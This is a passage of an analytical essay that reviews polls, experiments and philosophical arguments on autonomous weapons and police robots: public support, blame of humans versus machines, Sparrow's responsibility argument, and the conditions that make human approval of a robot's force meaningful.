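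Amnesty International, which campaigns for a ban, reported that 66% of opponents in this poll worried about crossing "a moral line" and 54% worried that the weapons would be unaccountable. It also noted that opposition had risen from 56% in a similar poll in January 2017. That poll covered 23 countries rather than 26, so some of the rise may reflect the countries Ipsos added.

Campaigners cite such figures because the Martens Clause in international law appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". It therefore matters whether people's objections are fixed or depend on the circumstances. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, found that opposition weakened when autonomous weapons had more military value than the alternatives. A review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), gives figures from a 2015 American experiment that appears to be his.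 Support was 61% when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than existing ones, and 41% when they were used for attack and worked no better. Support also rose when other countries or armed groups were developing them.

A survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter had found that about 55% of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. In *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), she objected that Horowitz had tested only circumstances that favoured the weapons. People in her survey had also raised civilian deaths, malfunctioning robots and the fear of a slippery slope. She argued that researchers should learn the context from people's explanations of their answers instead of writing it into the question.

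Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that a general question mixes people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons. A pacifist, for example, would oppose an autonomous weapon simply because it is a weapon. He also doubted that open-ended questions solve the problem, because many people have no formed opinion and find moral attitudes hard to put into words.

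Both criticisms are fair. Horowitz's experiment is good evidence that many people don't hold a fixed view. But the 20-point gap depends on the circumstances he chose, and a scenario about a massacre might have moved support just as far the other way. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of whether a human or a machine controls the weapon, because it varied the weapon's purpose and effectiveness but kept it autonomous throughout. Carpenter's method would show which worries people have, but not how many would drop their opposition if someone answered those worries.

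### A choice between two drones

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka addressed Horowitz's complaint in *Algorithmic Aversion?* by offering people two weapons that differ in who controls them. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group, in Nigeria. A commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and will attack it with a drone. Participants chose whether the commander should use a drone whose human pilot selects the target remotely or one whose computer program selects it with no human input after activation.

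The researchers gave different groups different information about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents, and reported the results as odds ratios. Odds are the number of people who choose one option divided by the number who choose the other. If 20 people out of 100 choose an option, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and an odds ratio of 2 would raise them to 0.5. The shares after the first row are calculated from the odds ratios and are approximate, because the statistical models also adjusted for characteristics such as age and politics.

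| Information about the risk to civilians | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, relative to the row above | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 times | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 times | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times (not significant) | about 66% |

When people were given no information about risk, they strongly preferred the pilot, partly because they expected him to make fewer mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans estimated the risk of misidentification at an average of about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Many people in the main experiment gave the same reason in their own words, saying, for example, that a person could better tell civilians from insurgents.

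Telling people that the risks were equal works like the equal-skill test suggested earlier for robot defenders. Around 87% still chose the pilot, which suggests that they had reasons other than skill, though some may not have believed the figures. Most people's preference was weak enough that a modest difference in the risk to civilians outweighed it, but about a third stayed with the pilot even when he was much more likely to hit the wrong people.

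Carpenter's objection applies here too, because no group was told that the autonomous drone was more dangerous. The group given no information partly makes up for this, since many of its members assumed it was anyway.

The experiment also came close to testing whether people want someone to blame. One group was told that the risks were equal and that military officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. They were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who were told only that the risks were equal. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to establish legal accountability for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than others to choose one. These results are surprising because over half of the opponents in the Ipsos poll said such weapons would be unaccountable. People may agree with an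 objection that a pollster reads out without basing their choice on it. Participants in the experiment may also have doubted that the officers would be punished.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka studied another objection, that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity. A month after the main experiment, they asked 836 of its participants how far they agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also described a machine that executes prisoners autonomously and asked whether it would violate the prisoners' dignity more seriously. They found limited evidence that people with greater concern for dignity were more opposed to the autonomous drone. Agreeing that only humans should kill humans is nearly the same as opposing the drone, so even a strong link between the two would have been hard to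 interpret.

Participants had to choose between two weapons, even if they opposed the whole operation. Those who preferred the pilot may have found either weapon acceptable, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that 93% of Americans would condemn an autonomous strike.

### Trust and blame as autonomy increases

In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They varied how much autonomy the human and the machine had, and separately measured support for the use of military force, trust in the system, and blame of the drone's operator when a mistake kills civilians. Asking people to choose between drones doesn't show which of these the controller affects. The researchers also distinguished trust in a system's reliability from interpersonal trust, the kind people have in one another.

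Moving from full human control to full machine control had little effect on trust in reliability. Interpersonal trust fell as the machine became more autonomous, and so did blame of the operator. The summary by Zwald and colleagues gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it isn't clear how much trust a fully autonomous weapon would lose.

The difference between the two kinds of trust fits the earlier suggestion that an operator raises a robot's perceived benevolence more than its perceived reliability. It is stronger evidence than the guard-robot experiments because Zwald and colleagues varied the control itself and studied a lethal weapon. However, interpersonal trust isn't the same as perceived benevolence, since people might trust a pilot for being honest or following orders rather than for being kind.

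The result for reliability is harder to reconcile with the survey in which people expected an autonomous drone to misidentify targets more often. People may expect a computer to be consistent but still think it might mistake a farmer with a spade for a man with a rifle. The format of the questions may also matter, because Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked people to estimate both drones' risks side by side, which encourages them to look for a difference.

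Trust and blame might both fall because people have less human judgement to rely on or condemn when the machine chooses the target. An army that made its drones more autonomous might therefore lose some of the public's trust while protecting its operators from criticism. The blame may shift to others, such as the robot's designer. In Moshkina and Arkin's survey, about 40% of participants considered the designer significantly responsible for a lethal mistake by a robot under a soldier's control, compared with 71% when the robot was autonomous.

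Support for an attack, like support for a policy, can differ from trust in whoever or whatever controls the weapon. A voter who wants a militia stopped may support a strike by either a piloted or an autonomous drone, but trust only the piloted one to spare the village. When police use a robot, people's views of the suspect and the police could affect their support more than whether a human or a machine controls it.

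### Four countries and two kinds of enemy

Most of these experiments used American participants, and several used terrorist targets, whom people may be unusually willing to kill. For *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what they told participants about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They also recorded their plans before collecting the data (preregistration), which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

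According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk affected support similarly in all four countries. The type of enemy had no significant effect, and Chinese participants were more supportive overall than the others. The centre gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether risk matters as much to people in Brazil or China as it did to the Americans choosing between two drones.

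The result for the type of enemy removes one reason to doubt the earlier findings, but only for a narrow range of targets. Most people would want to defeat both a terrorist group and an aggressive state. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people would react if the target were a protester or a frightened teenager with a gun. The low acceptance of robots for crowd control in Moshkina and Arkin's survey suggests that their reactions could differ greatly.

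In the 2018 Ipsos poll, more respondents in China than in the United States favoured autonomous weapons (32% compared with 24%), but more also opposed them (60% compared with 52%). Fewer Chinese respondents took neither side. Which country appears more favourable therefore depends on whether a researcher compares supporters or opponents.

### Nine countries in 2026

More recent polling comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. In January 2026 Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 to 7. Three of the uses involved lethal force:

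| Type of use | What people rated |
|---|---|
| Decision support | AI identifies potential targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | AI suggests options for attack during combat |
| Autonomous | An AI-controlled defence system detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

Among these, support was highest for decision support and lowest for the autonomous system, which was the least popular of all six uses in every country. Its average rating was still at least 4, the middle of the scale, in every country except the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Removing the human reduced support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones such as disrupting enemy communications.

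These results fit the earlier surveys, but they don't show the effect of human or machine control alone. The autonomous system destroys enemy units, while the other systems only identify targets or propose attacks, so people might have rated it lower because it kills directly. It is also a defence system, which probably made it more acceptable than an autonomous attack weapon would have been. A cleaner comparison would use one defence system that destroys the same units with and without a person's approval.

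Jungherr and colleagues found almost no relationship between a moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions and support for military AI across the six uses combined, though they had expected the objection to reduce support. The objection did predict lower ratings of the autonomous lethal system, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted higher ratings about four times as strongly. People's general opinion of AI may therefore affect their answers about weapons more than this moral objection does, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish that one opinion causes the other.

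Oddly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may think their country needs a powerful technology because its rivals will have it, or may just regard AI as important. Alternatively, some people may choose high numbers whatever the question. This would make most answers rise together, and could make the link between moral objections and lower support look weaker than it is.

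Support for the six uses also varied much more within countries than between them, with only about 5% of the variation between countries, despite the wars and alliances that divide these countries. A national average is therefore a poor guide to one citizen's view.

Another 2026 poll, conducted in February by Public First for Politico, asked more directly about human and AI control. torre.news' *One in three Germans in favor of AI-controlled killer bots* reports that 33% of Germans preferred AI systems in weapons even if their decisions were not entirely transparent, while 47% thought humans should stay in control. Support for AI was no higher than 22% in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or France. These figures come from a second-hand account, so they should be read with caution. People who disliked the AI option may also have been objecting to the lack of transparency rather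 than to AI control.

### Why different questions give different answers

Small changes in wording can change the size of a majority, even among the same people. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by an American advocacy group, asked 2,200 adults in March about AI and lethal force in war. Of these, 75% agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI, while 11% disagreed. But when asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 57% objected and 29% agreed.

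At least 4% must have agreed with both, even if everyone who disagreed with or was unsure about human judgement accepted the autonomous weapon. The true figure could be much higher. The two answers can be consistent, because someone might want human judgement as a general rule but allow an exception for incoming missiles. The second question may also have puzzled some people, because it began "Do you believe" but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

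Adding a military benefit can change the result much more. Imagine 100 people with these views:

- 25 oppose all armed drones.
- 15 accept armed drones but object to any machine that chooses human targets.
- 35 want whichever controller makes fewer mistakes, and assume that this is a human unless they learn otherwise.
- 25 accept either kind of drone.

A pollster could get very different results from them, assuming people who oppose all drones would, if forced to choose, pick the one that kills fewer civilians.

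| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do you support armed drones with human pilots? | 75 yes, 25 no |
| Do you support armed drones that choose their own targets? | 25 yes, 75 no |
| An autonomous drone would kill fewer civilians than a piloted one. Do you support using it? | 60 yes, 40 no |
| The autonomous drone would kill fewer civilians, and the commander will use one or the other. Which should he choose? | 85 autonomous, 15 piloted |

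Each person's values are the same across the four questions. A newspaper could accurately report either that 75% of these people oppose autonomous drones or that 85% prefer them. The first report would leave out that a third of the opponents also oppose piloted drones, and the second would leave out that some supporters chose autonomous drones only as the lesser evil. To find out how much it matters to people who controls the weapon, a pollster has to ask about a piloted weapon too and keep everything else the same.

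People's answers about a specific scenario aren't necessarily better informed than their answers to a general question. A general question is about allowing a weapon to be used in many future situations, so people can reasonably consider malfunctions, careless commanders and the other countries that will copy it. A scenario removes those worries by describing one attack and stating the risks. Someone can approve of that attack and still oppose the weapon, just as someone can admire a driver who sped a dying passenger to hospital and still want to keep the speed limit.

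The company behind the school drones could offer to replace its pilots with software and tell parents that the software would spray the wrong child less often. Many parents might then prefer the software, as most of the Americans did when the pilot was the greater danger to civilians. But the school board would have to vote without any record from real shootings to check the company's claim against.

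## Blame and the argument that a human must decide

Parents might accept that software would spray the wrong child less often than a pilot would, and still want to know who would be held responsible when it made that mistake. Some philosophers think nobody could fairly be held responsible for a killing that a machine had decided on, and conclude that people should never leave such a decision to a machine. A better safety record wouldn't resolve their objection, which is about who makes the decision.

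### The responsibility argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but the reason doesn't justify killing them. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should face trial when no human chose to drop the bombs. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

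1. Killing people in war is permissible only if someone can fairly answer for their deaths.
2. The machine can't answer for them.
3. The people who designed the machine or sent it out can't fairly answer for them either, because it made the decision itself.
4. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow argues that respect for the dead requires someone to be answerable for killing them. He thinks that an army treats its enemies like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for their deaths, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also makes the practical point that courts can't prosecute war crimes without a suspect. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, such as anti-personnel mines, which kill whoever happens to step on them.

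Some philosophers reply that respect doesn't require a culprit for every death, and that a weapon should be judged by whether it spreads the risk of wrongful death fairly. Suppose a city's police officers wrongly kill three people a year and robots would kill one. Residents could reasonably choose the robots, even if nobody would be to blame for that one death, provided the robots didn't all patrol the same poor neighbourhood. But the victim's family would still have nobody to question, and could be told only that the robots wrongly kill fewer people.

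Few people claim that today's machines can be held responsible for a death. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, notes that the dominant philosophical accounts limit moral agency to humans with certain powers, and exclude very young children, animals and computers. Sparrow considers future machines that form their own beliefs and values and learn from experience, but he finds it hard to see how anyone could hold even these responsible. A court could order an aircraft locked in a hangar, but it isn't clear that this would punish anyone.

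The claim that no human can be held responsible either is more open to dispute. Sparrow reasons that an agent acts autonomously when its actions come from its own ends, and that to this extent nobody else is responsible for them. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that the argument depends on an incoherent assumption. We take the difficulty to be that if the machine really makes its own decisions, it seems to be the kind of thing that can be held responsible for them, and if it only carries out its design, the people who designed and used it can be.

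Sparrow expects advanced machines to fall into a grey area, too independent for humans to be responsible for what they do but not independent enough to be responsible themselves. Yet humans may still be responsible for what such an agent does. If a six-year-old finds his father's loaded gun and decides to shoot a neighbour, the boy isn't fully responsible, and we blame the father for leaving the gun within reach.

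Military law has a similar rule for adults. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty when troops commit crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Soldiers are more autonomous than any existing robot, yet their autonomy doesn't by itself excuse the commander. The same reasoning could apply to a police chief who deploys a robot after tests show that it sprays the wrong person once in 200 uses. When it sprays a teacher, he can fairly be blamed for accepting that risk.

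A commander can't answer for everything a robot does. When a soldier commits a war crime that his commander should have prevented, the soldier is guilty of the killing and the commander of failing to stop it. If a robot takes the soldier's place, only the commander can be guilty, and even he isn't if the robot does something nobody had reason to expect. A minister could promise to accept responsibility for whatever the robots do, which would give victims' families someone to sue. But it would be unfair to imprison her for a killing she neither chose nor could have foreseen.

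The argument is therefore strongest against machines whose worst mistakes are unforeseeable. It is much weaker against a school drone programmed to spray anyone holding a rifle, because the company wrote that rule and could have foreseen that the drone would spray a teacher who had just seized it from an attacker. Sparrow himself sees no new ethical problem in missiles that only find their own way to a target.

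The responsible person can also be hard to identify, even when there is one. Chierici (2025) observes that the law may assign responsibility to the officers who deployed a system, but that an opaque recommendation makes it harder to trace the decision from them to the strike, even when a human makes the final choice. The Cove, an Australian Army forum, points out that commanders must already take responsibility for target recommendations from AI systems they did not build.

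Sparrow acknowledges that requiring a human to approve every use of lethal force would temporarily avoid the problem he describes. He expects armies to abandon the requirement eventually, because battles are getting faster and waiting for approval slows the weapon down. An approver must also be able to change the outcome, or may take the blame for a failure that he or she could not have prevented.

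### Dignity

A machine's decision to kill might wrong the victim even if someone could be held responsible for it. In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel to argue that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of our enemies. An officer who aims at a gunman can recognise him as a person and decide to spare him, whereas software only checks whether measurements of him pass a threshold. Sparrow thinks this explains people's unease better than the claim that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians, because he accepts that such practical objections don't rule out all uses against all targets.

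A reply to him, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that there is no real moral difference here between autonomous weapons and weapons that armies already accept. An artillery crew that shells a position several miles away, for example, doesn't see the people it kills or consider sparing any of them. If the crew shows its enemies enough respect, it is hard to explain why an officer who sends out a robot doesn't.

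This reply is stronger for war than for policing, because armies, unlike the police, shell people from miles away. We expect an officer to treat a suspect as an individual, which includes talking to him and giving him a chance to surrender. We expect the same of a remote operator, but he may not do it. A pilot hardly treats a pupil as an individual if he sprays her half a second after a red box appears around her.

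### Judgement in police use of force

A different objection is that machines lack the judgement that using force requires. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!*, applies it to the police, who have legal authority to use violence to protect people from an immediate threat. His "deadly design problem" is how to design a robot's encounters with people when it might use violence, or whether to rule out violence altogether. Engineers might teach a robot to recognise raised hands, but Asaro thinks it would be much harder to build in the existing legal guidelines on force.

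To apply a rule that allows force only against an immediate threat, a robot has to understand what people are trying to do, and they may be doing something its programmers never considered. A man who ignores a shouted order may be defiant or deaf. Another may reach into his jacket because the robot has just asked for his identification. A woman with a kitchen knife may be the attacker, or may have picked it up to defend herself from the man the robot is protecting.

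American law relies on this kind of understanding. Its test for deadly force, quoted by the New Statesman, takes the perspective of a "reasonable officer on the scene". The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, noted after Dallas that it generally makes no legal difference whether the officer uses a gun or a remotely controlled robot. The test is harder to apply when no officer sees the scene. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* adds that judges defer to the police partly because they assume officers have a special skill, and that automation would undermine this assumption. Officers who rarely made such decisions would get less practice and might become worse supervisors.

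Asaro asks researchers to stop designing any robot that uses violent and lethal force against people. As worded, this request would also cover remotely piloted robots, but the difficulty of programming judgement is a reason to oppose only robots that decide for themselves.

His objection also applies to force that doesn't kill. *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* (2023) criticizes the debate about autonomous weapons for taking place within a "killing paradigm". The paper was a response to a proposal by San Francisco's police to use bomb-disposal robots for deadly force, which news reports wrongly described as autonomous weapons. An autonomous police robot might more often grab, block or spray people than kill them. Sparrow's argument is about deaths and barely covers these cases, but misjudging whom to spray is wrong even if nobody dies.

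### Arkin's case for machines that follow the rules

Ronald Arkin, who surveyed attitudes to lethal robots with Moshkina, thinks machines might eventually follow the rules on using force better than people. In his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that a robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and can wait to fire until it is more certain because it doesn't have to protect itself. It might also combine information from many sensors faster than a soldier could, and report crimes by the humans it works with. He proposed an "ethical governor", separate software that would block any lethal action that broke the laws of war or the robot's orders.

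Arkin claims only that robots might do better than soldiers in some narrow situations. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. If the alternative to a robot is a frightened or vengeful human, the robot's occasional terrible mistakes aren't enough to rule it out.

The benefit of not needing self-defence could be large. Suppose 100 suspects suddenly reach into their jackets, and five of them have guns. Officers who fired at all of them would shoot 95 unarmed people. A robot could wait to see what each suspect pulled out, and at worst the police would lose five robots. *Policing Police Robots* likewise suggests that robots could reduce the danger to suspects as well as to officers. But waiting puts no people at risk only when the robot is the sole target. If each suspect is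 standing beside a hostage, the robot faces much the same choice as an officer.

A remotely controlled robot provides most of this benefit too, since its operator isn't in danger either. Duck of Minerva adds that a robot that can deliver a lethal attack can usually deliver tear gas or a stun grenade instead. Arkin's point about fear is therefore a better argument for sending a robot into the corridor in place of an officer than for letting the robot make the decision. His point about anger does favour autonomy, because a remote operator can still be angry. The Dallas officers who planned the robot bomb had just lost five colleagues.

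Arkin and Asaro mainly disagree about whether a programmer can turn the rules of force into instructions. An ethical governor can reliably block an attack on a surrendering man only if other software recognises that he is surrendering. This seems more achievable in Arkin's narrow military situations, such as an attack on a tank in an empty desert, than in a school corridor. A faulty rule can also affect more encounters than one person's bad judgement, because every robot that runs the same software follows it.

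### Preferring, expecting and blaming

None of these arguments depends on a vote, but the public's moral judgements affect whether it will accept a robot. Researchers have asked ordinary people about human and machine decisions in three ways, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a rescuer can reach either the man under the beam or the child two rooms away, and reaches the man. One person could give all of these answers:

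| What the researcher measures | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred decider | Should a fire officer or a robot choose whom to help? | The officer |
| Norm | What should the officer do? What should the robot do? | Both should help the child |
| Blame, from 0 to 100 | The child died. How much blame does the decider deserve? | 40 for the officer, 20 for the robot |

It is consistent to want a human to decide while holding humans and robots to the same norm and blaming the robot less. Someone with these views may want a human to decide because they think only a human can deserve blame. Someone else may blame the robot more but still prefer that it decide because it saves more people.

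### Who should decide?

The evidence that people prefer a human to decide is fairly consistent. In nine studies, reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found that people disliked machines making driving, legal, medical and military decisions, partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind. The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* found that people were also averse to moral advice from an AI, even when a human gave the same advice. People who agreed with the AI still expected to disagree with it in future.

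The strength of the preference depends on the decision. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* compares the trolley and footbridge dilemmas. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway train will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Participants in this case cared more about who made the choice than about the choice itself, and they objected to an AI making it. In the footbridge dilemma, where saving the group means pushing someone to his death, they objected to the push whoever chose it, since people who reject an act altogether have less reason to care who orders it.

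Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues (2024) distinguish high-stakes dilemmas, which are about life and death, from low-stakes ones, whose consequences are serious but not lethal. In a preregistered study published in 2026 by members of the same group, with samples of 162 and 247, participants preferred that a human decide in life-or-death dilemmas but not in everyday ones.

This is better evidence that stakes matter than the earlier contrast between Pepper's household requests and the videos of attacks. It also suggests that people don't simply dislike machines. But samples of this size could miss a modest preference in everyday cases, and life-or-death dilemmas are also less familiar, which could explain some of the difference. We also can't infer whether people who prefer a human to a machine would accept a robot that proposes whom to save and waits for a person's approval.

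### Blame for a drone strike

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, reports experiments based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. In the scenario, the military has found terrorists preparing a suicide bombing, and commanders have approved a missile strike, but a child is in the blast zone. Whoever controls the missile either launches it or cancels the strike. In the first experiment, 720 people each read about one decision by a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI. The table shows the percentage who called the decision morally wrong.

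| Decider | Cancelled the strike | Launched the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% |
| Drone or AI | 20% | 28% |

Blame followed a similar pattern. Cancelling rather than launching increased blame by about 14 points more for the pilot than for the machines, on a scale from 0 to 100. This difference was small (0.22 standard deviations), but it appeared again when 549 people judged a pilot or an AI.

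The difference in blame does not come from holding humans and machines to different standards, since participants held them to similar ones. Malle and colleagues asked other participants what the pilot, AI or drone should do before revealing what it did. About 83% said the pilot should launch, 83% said the AI should, and 80% said the drone should.

Malle and colleagues think the difference between drone and pilot comes from the justifications people accept. A pilot who launches can say he was carrying out an approved strike, while one who cancels has gone against his commanders. Participants may have seen the drone as outside the chain of command, with less excuse for launching and less duty to obey. When the researchers gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, although this change narrowly missed statistical significance. The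 difference between drone and pilot also shrank, and was no longer clear, when the researchers called the drone "autonomous" only once.

If this is right, a human who can veto a strike still faces pressure to approve it. He might expect to be blamed more for sparing the child than a machine would be. Telling the public that he has full authority could make it easier for him to refuse.

In the first experiment, Malle and colleagues excluded from the analysis participants who denied that the machine could be a moral agent, writing, for instance, that it was only a machine. These participants made up 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone, and most had given the machine little or no blame. The percentages in the table therefore describe only people willing to judge a machine morally, who may be just half of the public when the machine is a drone.

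### Sacrificing one person to save four

The most common experiment in this research takes place in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes, and a repairman or a repair robot can save them by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one other miner. In the first study, published in 2015, Americans blamed the human far more for sacrificing the one miner than for letting the four die. They blamed the robot more evenly. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, repeated the experiment in Japan, and then ran a new version in both countries in which the decider opens a chute and drops the one miner onto the track. These are the average blame ratings, from 0 to 100:

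| Experiment | Human sacrifices one | Robot sacrifices one | Human lets four die | Robot lets four die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 29 |
| Japan, diverted train | 38 | 36 | 22 | 30 |
| Japan and United States, chute | 41 | 42 | 14 | 24 |

People in all three experiments blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. Only the 2015 participants blamed the human much more than the robot for acting, so the conclusion about inaction is the safest. In the chute experiment, the difference for inaction was larger in Japan (0.42 standard deviations) than in the United States (0.24), where it wasn't statistically significant by itself. In both countries, however, people who had said it was permissible to open the chute blamed the robot about 17 points more than the human for keeping it closed.

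About 55% of Americans thought it permissible for the robot to open the chute, and 57% for the human. In Japan, 51% thought it permissible for the robot but only 40% for the human. Japanese participants were also less likely to reject the idea of judging a robot morally (19% compared with 25%). Participants in the two countries thus differed in whether they applied separate norms to robots, but not clearly in how much extra blame they gave a robot that did nothing, so separate norms can't fully explain that blame.

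Trust doesn't seem to explain the differences between the Japanese and American participants either. The Japanese participants rated the robot as more trustworthy, at 6.5 out of 10 compared with 6.0, but these ratings didn't predict the differences in norms or in willingness to judge the robot. The two groups weren't closely matched, since the Japanese were students with an average age of 21 and the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37.

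Komatsu and colleagues point out that people may be excusing the human rather than condemning the robot. People can easily imagine a repairman freezing at the thought of killing a colleague. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) likewise conclude from their research that people grant humans justifications because they can imagine being in their position, and don't do the same for machines. Malle and Scheutz suggest that machines will have to state their reasons. This might help a rescue robot that stays still because moving the beam would bring down the roof, although people can understand a robot's reason without sympathising with the robot.

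The difference in blame between humans and robots also depends on details of the story. Scheutz and Malle's earlier paper, also titled *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives*, used a version in which the miner's body slows the train. The 199 participants blamed sacrificing him more than doing nothing (42 compared with 22), with no clear difference between robot and human. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, Malle and Scheutz showed people drawings of the decider and found the usual difference for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one. A rescue robot on tracks might therefore get more blame for doing nothing than a humanoid one, even if both run the same software.

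### Choosing whom to rescue

In the mine scenario, saving more people always requires action, so we can't tell whether participants want robots to save as many people as possible or expect them to do something. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Innocence over utilitarianism* by using a rescue at sea. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the two motorboaters or the fisherman, and doing nothing isn't an option.

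Across eight experiments with 3,752 people and a web survey of about 19,000, participants judged the robot more favourably for saving the innocent fisherman than for saving the two people who had caused the crash. In the first experiment, they judged the human lifeguard about equally for either choice. When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally guilty, participants favoured the robot that saved two people. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly to whichever moral rule stands out in the situation.

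This goes against the common idea that people simply want machines to save as many people as possible. A rescue robot programmed to do that might anger the public by saving two drunk drivers before the cyclist they hit. But the robot shouldn't necessarily save the cyclist first. Paramedics don't normally ask who caused a crash before treating the injured, and a robot that did could easily misjudge who was at fault.

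A difference in the questions asked may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that people applied the same norm to the pilot, the drone and the AI. Malle and colleagues asked what each should do before any decision was made, while Sundvall and colleagues asked people to judge a decision the lifeguard had already made. People might want both lifeguards to save the fisherman and still forgive the human more readily for choosing otherwise. Asking the same participants both questions would show whether people hold robots to a different rule or only forgive them less for breaking the same one.

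### Does blaming the machine let people off?

People who say they blame a robot may also blame its makers. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that participants who blamed an AI system for harm also blamed its developers more. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that people gave a car about as much blame as the company and programmer behind it, and suggests that some may have blamed the car as a stand-in for the company. A high blame rating for a robot is therefore poor evidence that people think it can answer for a death in Sparrow's sense.

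The person who chose to use the machine may escape blame more easily. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating a decision with moral consequences to a machine than to another person. This is consistent with Zwald and colleagues' finding that people blame a drone's operator less as the drone becomes more autonomous. The laboratory experiment didn't involve a killing, and its participants didn't face the questions from journalists and lawyers that a police chief would. But if the effect carries over, a chief would have a reason to prefer an autonomous robot even if it made worse decisions than his officers.

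## When human oversight changes the decision and when it does not

A police chief who wants a robot to act quickly and the public to feel reassured could have an officer approve each use of force. The officer makes a difference only if he stops the robot when it is wrong. Oversight therefore works only if the person has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. Someone who lacks any one of these may approve every proposal without affecting what the robot does.

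### The four conditions

Suppose the police robot facing the woman with the umbrella mistakes the umbrella for a rifle and asks Officer Reyes to approve pepper spray. To catch the mistake, Reyes needs information that doesn't depend on it. If his screen shows only a red box labelled "rifle", he can't tell that the software is wrong, however carefully he looks, but a clear view of the umbrella's handle might be enough to show him.

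He also needs time to look, particularly if he is on the loop, where the robot sprays unless he stops it first.

Reyes also needs to know how the machine fails. He may be good at reading people in the street and still not know that this software often confuses umbrellas with rifles. He may also lose his skills if the robot handles nearly every encounter.

A "refuse" button alone does not give an operator authority. If Reyes has to justify every refusal in writing but no approvals, or if his sergeant reprimands officers who slow the robot down, he will learn to approve. The extra blame that Malle and colleagues found for pilots who cancel an approved strike may add to this pressure.

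An officer with plenty of time but no useful information can't oversee a decision effectively, and neither can one with perfect information but only half a second to act. Small weaknesses also add up. If each of the four conditions held in 90% of encounters, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 66% (0.9⁴).

An officer who often refuses the robot's proposals may still not improve its decisions. Suppose the robot proposes 1,000 sprays, and 100 of them are aimed at the wrong person.

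| What the officer does | Proposals rejected | Wrong people sprayed | Justified sprays | Share of sprays that hit the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 100 | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Rejects 60 wrong proposals and 45 justified ones | 105 | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

The officer who rejects at random and the one who looks carefully have almost the same rejection rate, so a police force that published only this rate would make them look equally useful.

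### Giving up a correct judgement

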